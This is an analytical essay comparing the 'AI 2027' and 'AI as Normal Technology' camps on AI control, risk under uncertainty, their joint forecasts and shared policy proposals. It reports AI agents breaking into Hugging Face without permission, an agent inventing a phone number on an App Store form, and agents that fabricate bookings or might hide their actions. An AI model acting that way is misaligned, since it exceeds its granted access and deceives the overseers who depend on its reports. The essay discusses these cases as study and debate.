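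Alexander had reached that conclusion in July. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he lists mitigating factors, including that a cybersecurity test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards. He still calls the incident a "textbook-perfect" case of misalignment. The agents were in a sense only doing what OpenAI had told them to, but he says misalignment was always going to look like that. AI 2027 had argued that companies would train agents to succeed at tasks, and that the agents would come to want success in ways nobody intended. If that explains the break-in, it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in the Knight Institute essay that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

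Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the break-in primarily as a security failure. They say that OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately against its own agents and that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. But they disagree with security specialists who think companies only need to apply decades-old methods. They write that control is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They want money for new research, for turning known techniques into usable tools, and for changing how companies work so that they use those tools. They think an extra dollar is more likely to do good in control than in alignment.

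These two interpretations are compatible, because Alexander explains why the agents tried to break in and Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they succeeded. If known methods would have stopped the agents, the incident can't show whether control would work against AI far more capable than its overseers. It does show that people who want to withhold power from AI must also prevent it from taking power it wasn't given, since nobody had given these agents access to Hugging Face.

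Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in the incident because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That gave society a warning, and it reacted fiercely. But people can react only to incidents they discover. Alexander asks how many others nobody has noticed, and whether a smarter model would have tried to hide what it did. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves were describing other cases involving OpenAI's agents that had only just come to light.

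Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. These concessions are significant because their case for control relied partly on businesses protecting themselves out of self-interest. OpenAI says that a research model it used only internally carried out most of the break-in. No customer had bought that model, so none could punish the company by switching to a safer one. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

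## How to act on risks that cannot be given a firm probability

Nobody can yet show whether overseers could control AI far more capable than they are, so governments have to decide how much to spend on reducing a danger whose size they don't know. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the risk may be zero, and that research or observation could show whether it is.

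### Asteroids and nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor's model case of epistemic uncertainty is the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Unless someone diverted it, the asteroid was already going to hit or miss, so the 2% reflected only how well astronomers had measured its path, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects "stochastic" uncertainty about how the future will unfold, which more observation is unlikely to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor class the uncertainty about misalignment as epistemic because the case for expecting misalignment rests on assumptions about AI systems that research might confirm or refute.

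Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, calls the distinction between nuclear war and AI catastrophe incoherent. He argues that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the lower and upper quartiles for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 were 16% and 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. A god who knew the future would give each catastrophe a probability of either 0% or 100%. Unknown facts could also decide the outcome in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents. Alexander concedes that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is only one of degree.

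Wide disagreement about nuclear war doesn't make the distinction incoherent, because people can disagree about either kind of uncertainty. The two kinds also differ in practice, since a few more weeks of telescope time will answer the asteroid question, while the nuclear one depends on decisions nobody has made. But misalignment doesn't fit well with the asteroid, because whether an advanced AI is misaligned depends partly on how companies choose to build it, and there is no agreed measurement that would settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences in worldview behind the dispute.

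The asteroid also shows that a speculative risk can deserve action while it is still uncertain. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued a formal warning on 29 January 2025, when the chance of impact was 1.3% (IAWN, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, 2025). SMPAG, which advises space agencies on missions, then began discussing what to do but considered it premature to recommend any mission (SMPAG, 2025). The network planned a further warning if the chance passed 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground (IAWN, *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, 2025). The chance peaked at 3.1% (Scientific American, *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*, 2026) and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February (IAWN, *Final Notification*). The agencies could take low-cost steps at a low probability and keep expensive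 ones for a higher probability because they all trusted the same estimate.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates

Before the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter post *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no one can give a firm probability for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers (a reference class). A poker player can calculate the odds from a precise model of the game. For asteroids, scientists combine both methods, using data on thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no agreed model. People have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a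 superintelligence or lose control of it.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months debating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

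Asking language models for a probability doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers, whose answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But language models learn from much of the same text, including people's published guesses, so their agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right.

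*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that nobody can even list the harms advanced AI might cause, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown. But its remedy is to construct hypothetical disasters systematically, which is closer to the method of AI 2027 than to anything in the Knight Institute essay.

A Metaculus employee defended putting numbers on such risks in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that governments have to think about nuclear escalation even though it also has hardly any precedents. People who avoid numbers use words like "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. Forecasts can also show how a risk is changing. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published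 an article saying it wouldn't happen. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good case for forecasting wars, where new evidence arrives every week and the outcome is soon known. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of geopolitical events and AI milestones, and object only to basing policy on forecasts of extinction.

### One precaution at three levels of risk

A simplified example shows how much the case for a precaution depends on the estimated risk. Suppose a precaution costs $20,000 per person, or about 2.4% of American output each year for ten years, and halves the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. The benefit per person is then $10 million multiplied by half the risk.

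| Risk without the precaution | Expected benefit per person | Cost per person | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 1% | $50,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $500,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

A government's decision would change at a risk of 0.4%. The superforecasters' median estimate is just below that and the AI experts' median is far above it, so the decision would depend on whose guesses the government preferred.

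Policymakers can't rely on track records to tell which forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would report a 0.1% risk as 1%, and so would wrongly recommend a precaution that is justified at 1% but not at 0.1%. They calculate that detecting the flaw would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. This is the best argument against basing an expensive policy on such estimates.

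But if the government rejects the precaution because it trusts none of the estimates, the risk is unchanged. On the example's assumptions, rejecting the precaution is right only if the risk is below 0.4%, so the government is in effect assuming that it is. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues more generally that people have to work with rough, contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

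Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the example assumes too much about the precaution. If the precaution cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a half, the break-even probability would rise to 4%. If it made disaster more likely, as they fear some restrictions on AI would, no probability of disaster could justify it. They are right that the effects of a policy can be as uncertain as the risk. That uncertainty also weakens their claim, in the earlier essay, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

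Economists have tried to calculate how much governments should spend on reducing AI risk when they can choose any amount. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes in the main version of his model that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend nothing if the risk over the next decade is 0.1%, but 8.3% of GDP every year if it is 0.5% and 15.8% if it is 1%. Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with other assumptions. The best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, but the average across all of them was 8.1% of GDP.

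These results answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that some arguments about extinction resemble Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small the chance that he exists. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, even a minute risk outweighs everything else. Jones's main results don't rely on this reasoning, since they give future generations no weight, but they do depend on the range of 0% to 2%, which is itself a judgment, and on guesses about how effective the spending would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption a year even at the lowest expert estimates of the risk, but it assumes that the spending would make a good outcome certain.

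### What early 2020 shows about waiting

Alexander's more important objection is that dismissing speculative risks would be a mistake even if the category made sense. He cites a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, published on 3 March 2020, about two schools of thought on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its exponential spread in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" distrusted the extrapolation because the world usually doesn't change very fast, even if they couldn't say exactly where it would fail. Alexander recalls people insisting that there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the argument for one still relied on unproven assumptions. He thinks they should have acted on their best guess, since the virus was dangerous and already beyond containment, and trade and travel connected the whole world.

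He anticipates the objection that he picked a scare that came true and left out scares that didn't, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. He says he only wants people to use expert judgment, cost-benefit analysis and common sense, rather than act as though they were certain something is safe when they are very uncertain about it.

The comparison is fair about that error but tells us little about how much to spend on reducing AI risks. By March 2020 people could count cases and knew of earlier pandemics, so they had much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on AI risks, monitor how people use AI, and choose policies that help on balance even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Alexander acknowledges that he is inferring their advice to neglect speculative risks. But their rule for choosing policies does exclude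 precautions that are worthwhile only if the danger is real. In February 2020 it would have allowed a government to stock up on masks, which are useful in any epidemic, but probably not to restrict travel.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for treating restrictions differently, which would apply even if the estimates were somewhat better. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop certain models limits freedom in this sense, but funding defences against AI risks does not. A government that imposes such a limit must be able to justify it, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not a sufficient justification. They report that many independent critics opposed California's AI safety bill because they thought the government was exceeding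 its legitimate authority for unconvincing reasons.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its seals, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Since AI could endanger everyone, Price thinks the burden of proof is on people who want to set the concern aside, and that they need an exceptionally strong case.

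The two standards conflict less than they seem to, because Price is writing about when to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about when to coerce people. A government could investigate a danger on weak evidence and demand much better evidence before it bans anything. But people who never agreed to bear a risk can also reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible. If a company's experiment might kill its neighbours, their freedom is at stake as well as the company's.

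Alexander accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of exempting their own concerns from these standards. They worry that AI will erode social trust, for example, but nobody has a precise model of that risk, and Alexander says it isn't clear whether AI will weaken trust or strengthen it. He also asks whether measures to stop AI from entrenching bias could pass their test of legitimacy, since people disagree about those measures too.

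He is right about social trust. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to earlier technologies that disrupted society, but they reject such loose comparisons when forecasters use them to estimate the risk of extinction. His criticism is weaker for bias, because researchers can examine the decisions of existing systems and show whom they harm, which is the kind of public justification Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

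### Dangers that may be decades away

The two sides also disagree about when to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a world of advanced but controllable AI. They see no need to plan beyond that world because they reject a fast takeoff and think people can better anticipate what follows once it arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how far away "whatever comes next" might be. Alexander guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, though he allows that they might accept 25 or 200. He bases this on their comparison with the early Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have foreseen electricity. He expects transformative AI much sooner, but argues that even on their schedule it would be a problem for people's children. His examples of past failures to prepare are climate change, which an earlier build-up of nuclear power would have eased, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance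 and the housing shortage in large cities. He concedes that preparing helps less when a danger is more distant and harder to foresee, but thinks it still helps.

His examples are easier than the case he uses them to support, because doctors already knew that overusing antibiotics bred resistance, and cities already knew how to build houses. Someone in 1780 who wanted to make electricity safe wouldn't have known where to start, and early rules might well have protected people from the wrong thing. AI researchers today are better placed, because they can already study deception and loss of control in existing systems.

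Whether to wait depends on what people will learn by waiting and how long the remedy takes. Asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, was fading from view in the spring of 2025, and most astronomers assumed that they wouldn't see it again until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). If the chance of it hitting the Earth had still been 3% when it disappeared, waiting for certainty would have left about four years to deflect it or prepare the places in its path. Space agencies would have had good reason to start designing a mission without waiting, even though they would probably never have flown it.

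Preparation can also cost less each year when the danger is further away. In Jones's model, the best policy against a 1% risk is to spend 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, but 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because the work can be spread over more years. Jones assumes that people already know what to spend the money on. For a danger fifty years away they mostly don't, so it makes more sense to pay for research and for people who understand the problem than for defences against a particular AI system that nobody can yet describe.

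## The joint statement of November 2025 and its predictions

The two teams disagree about how soon AI will become hard to control, which is one factor in how urgently governments should prepare. Yet in 2025 they had similar expectations for the next few years. They discovered this at the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown, where participants looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none. The joint statement appeared on Asterisk's blog. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, drafted it from conversations with the other signers at the workshop, at an AI conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The statement's first five points are mostly predictions, and the other six concern alignment and policy.

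### Normal until strong AGI, and not after

The signers first agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They reason that, before then, people will probably be able to switch to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. If AI automates one part of AI research, for example, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. They expect AI to remain mostly a tool that can't work alone for long, and industries to hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust it.

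The two sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within a decade. By definition, it would be better than people at taking up new tasks, so anyone who lost one task to it couldn't count on finding another that they did better than the AI did.

Neither side conceded much by signing, because both agreements follow largely from the definition of strong AGI. But the agreements narrow the dispute to whether and when strong AGI will arrive, since both sides accept that it would overturn ordinary life if it came in the near future. The AI 2027 side thinks it will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower route, if there is one.

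The first agreement also describes what AI should look like now, and parts of that description no longer seem accurate. In January 2026 Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had hundreds of AI agents build a web browser from scratch in a week of uninterrupted work. They wrote more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. So agents can already work alone for long periods, though not yet well enough to finish a product like this. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to call undramatic. AI 2027 had allowed for this by noting that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

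### What the signers thought possible and what they thought probable

The signers were much surer of some predictions than of others.

| Prediction | How sure the signers were | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI saturates most existing benchmarks in the next few years | Likely | On course |
| AI saturates every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | Still possible |
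| AI still regularly fails at tasks people find fairly simple | Probable | True so far |
| AI can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029 | Possible | Open |
| AI is not dependable enough for high-assurance settings in 2029 | Possible | Open |
| Strong AGI does not arrive before 2029 | Probable | The AI 2027 authors no longer clearly expect this |
| The world in early 2029 looks basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs | Probable | True so far |
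| AI can't independently discover new science in early 2029 | Part of the same picture, with no separate hedge | In serious doubt |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | "Will" in the heading, "could" in the text | No date to check against |

The signers wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI failed to book a flight in 2029, which is weaker than forecasting that it would fail. They compared AI with a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London instead of Paris. An AI might get lost in the website for no obvious reason, fail to make the booking and then lie about having made it. The AI 2027 authors think such flaws will plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

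The signers thought an AI could score superbly on benchmarks and still leave a traveller lost, because it can do well on average and still fail worse than any person would. Small error rates also compound. If a booking takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 82% of bookings (0.99²⁰).

The comparison with the internet is the weakest of the predictions, as the signers partly concede by saying it is hard to formalise. It comes close to a full description of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines now do far more physical work than people do, and still leave people plenty to do. The comparison is only a minimum for AI 2027, which predicts that something more important than any earlier technology will follow very quickly.

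### What a saturated benchmark shows

The signers considered a benchmark saturated when a single AI system, without special tuning for each test, matches or beats human experts on all its tasks. They thought this could happen even to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% within a year of the statement. They also mentioned Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues still counted it among the unsaturated benchmarks in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*.

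Both sides therefore expected high scores, but they disagreed about what the scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they are poor measures of what people take them to measure. For example, SWE-bench counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automatic tests, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the software's maintainers would reject most of the fixes that pass. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor can expect AI to saturate the benchmarks within a few years and still expect people to outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years.

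They also explain why the gap might persist. A benchmark needs precisely specified tasks that a computer can grade, and companies can train models on such tasks. Some platforms both run the tests and supply the training. Scores could then rise quickly while models improve much more slowly at the messier parts of a job, which nobody can grade automatically. Several of the same researchers found in another paper that agents' reliability had improved far less than their average accuracy.

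AI 2027 accepts that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but considers it smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It regards some benchmarks, such as the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The acceleration at Anthropic gives this view some support, because AI could hardly have contributed much to it if the skills that benchmarks measure were useless in a real laboratory. But the acceleration doesn't show how large the gap is in law or medicine, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to matter most.

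Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent may fail because a website requires it to prove that it is human, and few researchers can afford to spend $1,000 on each of several hundred test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long task in the real world, people help it past incidental obstacles, and researchers read the record of what it did.

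They tested this by asking an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app, a guide to breathing exercises, because they were more interested in the paperwork. The agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. These tasks are much more like booking a flight than solving a coding puzzle. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent most of the remaining $975 or so checking every few minutes for the decision. Partway through, without being told to, it found a cheaper way to check.

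The agent made two mistakes. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so one of them had to step in. It also gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers didn't notice the fake number until they reviewed the records later. They suspect that the agent may have made it up because they had told it that it was taking a test.

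This run fits what the signers expected, since the agent handled a long, tedious job almost alone and then made something up on a form. One run of a model now several generations old can't establish how often agents fail, but it does show that such failures need not stop AI from having large effects. A spammer who wanted to submit thousands of apps wouldn't mind a few false phone numbers, and the researchers warned Apple a month before they published.

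### Whether AI has begun to discover new science

The evidence against the prediction about science is much stronger. In August 2026 staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial exceptions, all lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove this but made progress on the related problem of showing how many of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), it worked for a day and a half and coordinated about 60 copies of itself. TechSpot reported that the human input was mostly encouragement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real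 idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one.

In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, the model still produced the proof, but people supplied part of the direction.

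Then on 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He had guided the search, first in a simpler mathematical setting and then in one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experts still had to check that the theorem in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

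VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several more results from the same ten days, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and solutions to combinatorial conjectures, some from a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system on a laptop.

Whether these results refute the signers depends on what they meant by "independently" and "science". People still choose the problems and usually suggest the first strategies, so none of the results qualifies if independence means choosing one's own question. But that is a stricter standard than we apply to people. A doctoral student who solves a problem set by her supervisor has still made a discovery, even if the supervisor kept encouraging her. By the standard we apply to people, the August result was independent, and it came about nine months after the statement.

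Mathematics is a less convincing example of science. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, a computer can check their proofs, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to do well first at work that can be checked this precisely. VentureBeat's list also includes physics, such as a candidate theory of quantum gravity, but that theory is still mathematics until an experiment shows whether it describes the world. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks the ability will carry over to other sciences because so much of science is engineering plus mathematics. He told a conference that models could become "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within 12 months. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can check his forecast yet.

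The best evidence against Brown comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's side. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave them to leading AI agents. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars to spend and no way to look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both.

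The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, the agents added caveats to their results instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

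In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this study's weaknesses. It covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan are also known for a particular position on self-improvement, which they say could have influenced the work. Their co-authors don't all share that position, and they disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just become stuck on their early ideas.

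In mathematics, Claude could try approach after approach to the zeta function because it could tell when a proof failed. The agents in the study had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing, and they judged badly. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what is hard for AI, but it doesn't show that the prediction is right, because the signers were describing what AI would be unable to do in early 2029. If mathematics counts, they have already been proved wrong. If it doesn't, AI has more than two years left to make a discovery in some other science, and it would be rash to assume it won't.

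The signers also expected people to move on to whatever AI couldn't yet do. That prediction has held up better, and mathematicians may be starting to make this shift. Axios quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, predicting the end of an "era of proof scarcity". Alpöge's proof came without a paper explaining it, so mathematicians now have 17 million lines of code to understand.

### The end of the agreement about 2029

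*AI 2027* agreed, but "only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo could sign this prediction only because he had moved his median date from 2028 to 2030 since the paper came out.

The agreement lasted almost exactly a year. In August 2026 the forecasters reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is close to what the statement calls strong AGI, would arrive before 2028. The upper end of that range contradicts the statement. A forecaster at the lower end could still agree with it, but only by giving less than a 15% chance that such AI would arrive during 2028, which would be odd for someone who expects AI to be doing AI researchers' whole job by then. The new forecasts, however, assume that nobody deliberately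 slows AI down, a condition that the statement didn't include.

Narayanan and Kapoor never expected strong AGI soon. In his July keynote, Narayanan still described AI as a technology that will greatly amplify what people can do, and advised his audience to build skills that complement it. So the two sides now disagree strongly about what will happen in 2027 and 2028, which they didn't when they signed the joint statement.

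### The metrics they promised

The signers ended by saying they were still working together on metrics that could show early which of the two futures was coming, and told readers to "stay tuned". Thirteen months later, they do not seem to have published any.

The nearest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the project behind the App Store test. Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers launched it in April 2026, and its members hold a range of views about AI's future. None of the AI 2027 authors is a member, but Carlini commented on the design of the first test, and Kokotajlo and Cotra took part in conversations that informed the project. The group planned a new test every month or two, on subjects from AI research to governance.

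CRUX provides part of the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, since it can show that agents can do something before many people use them for it. But it isn't designed to settle the dispute. Each test is a single run that nobody can repeat exactly, and it is hard to separate what the agent did from the help it received, so the results can't be plotted as a trend. The two sides also didn't agree in advance on which results would favour whom, and both would have predicted an agent that publishes an app with two mistakes.

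The study of open-ended research comes closer, because the two sides expect different results from it over the next year. If AI 2027 is right about 2027, reviewers should soon start accepting the agents' papers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, agents should keep failing in much the same ways even as their benchmark scores rise. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with new models and more papers. They also say they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team, people who expect them to be wrong. Kokotajlo or Lifland would be an obvious choice. If the two sides agreed beforehand on how many accepted papers would change each side's mind, the signers would have the metric they promised.

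## The policies both sides accept and where agreement stops

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone has a metric that distinguishes the two futures, so the second half of the joint statement lists measures its signers would support in either one. A few months earlier, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander had called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents" and written that many of their recommendations matched his own team's. Their remaining policy disagreement is mostly about whether to slow AI development and restrict who can build powerful systems.

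### The shared list

In Asterisk, the signers ask governments to require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. They also want companies to report in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI, which is hard to do while companies hold most of the evidence. The AI 2027 authors want outsiders to see what a company is doing before it hands its research over to AI. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare another reason in August 2026. A chatbot used by 100 million Americans could affect an election if it secretly favoured its maker's preferred candidate, and outsiders would be more likely to notice if they could see how the company had trained it.

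The signers want independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor consider audits an ordinary way to control any complex technology. AI 2027 puts more weight on the timing, because in its scenario the company uses the dangerous model internally before any customer has access to it.

Both sides want stronger protection for whistleblowers. In AI 2027, an insider leaks a memo to the press, and the public learns that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a system like Agent-4, but they have conceded that AI companies neglect basic precautions, and an employee may be the only person able to report it.

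A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test its systems in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a proposal for one in 2024. A safe harbour suits their view because many harms appear only when people use a product, and outsiders are well placed to find them. Kokotajlo wants many outside groups to judge safety because a government regulator employs only a few people, who may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence.

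The two teams also want governments to hire people who can track what AI can do and how far it has spread. The joint statement gives these experts work that fits each view. They would evaluate models for national security dangers and coordinate defences that organisations other than AI companies have to put in place. A power company, for example, may have to repair its own software before attackers use a new model to find the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of defence resilience. The AI 2027 authors also need officials who would recognise an intelligence explosion early enough to respond.

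All the signers oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. This agreement does not extend to future AI. Narayanan thinks people will already have lost if AI ever holds legal authority. The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for a good outcome, however, eventually puts AI in charge of nuclear missiles so that it can refuse a groundless order to launch them. The plan allows this only around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AI is aligned.

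The AI 2027 team signed on to spreading AI through the economy because AI products have immediate benefits, people learn about AI's weaknesses by using it, and defenders can use it against cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI produces benefits only through diffusion. The signers add that they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

Lastly, both sides want governments to watch for rapid AI self-improvement carried out in secret. AI 2027 warns of an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor think secrecy would prevent oversight of even a less dramatic advance.

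### Why opposed forecasts can support one policy

A policymaker doesn't need to know which forecast is right to support a policy that helps in both cases. Whistleblower protection, for example, could help employees expose a hidden intelligence explosion if AI 2027 is right, or a faked safety test if AI as Normal Technology is right.

The two teams disagree about an expensive slowdown because its value depends on whether superintelligence is near. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown brings a net gain of 20 units if superintelligence is near and a net loss of 5 units if AI is a normal technology. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if the chance that superintelligence is near exceeds 5 ÷ (20 + 5), or 20%. For almost any such threshold, the AI 2027 team puts the chance above it and the AI as Normal Technology team puts the chance below it.

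Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he would oppose a slowdown if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and lean towards one if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Since he has no idea which is true, he supports work that is useful either way, such as secure hardware, pandemic defences and mathematical proofs that software is safe. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is worth doing but says it won't be enough if superintelligence comes.

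Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a transparency law would matter but wouldn't "really change the situation", because the companies would still be racing. His objection applies to the signers' list too, since a measure that both sides accept may still be too weak if one side's forecast is right.

### What is already law

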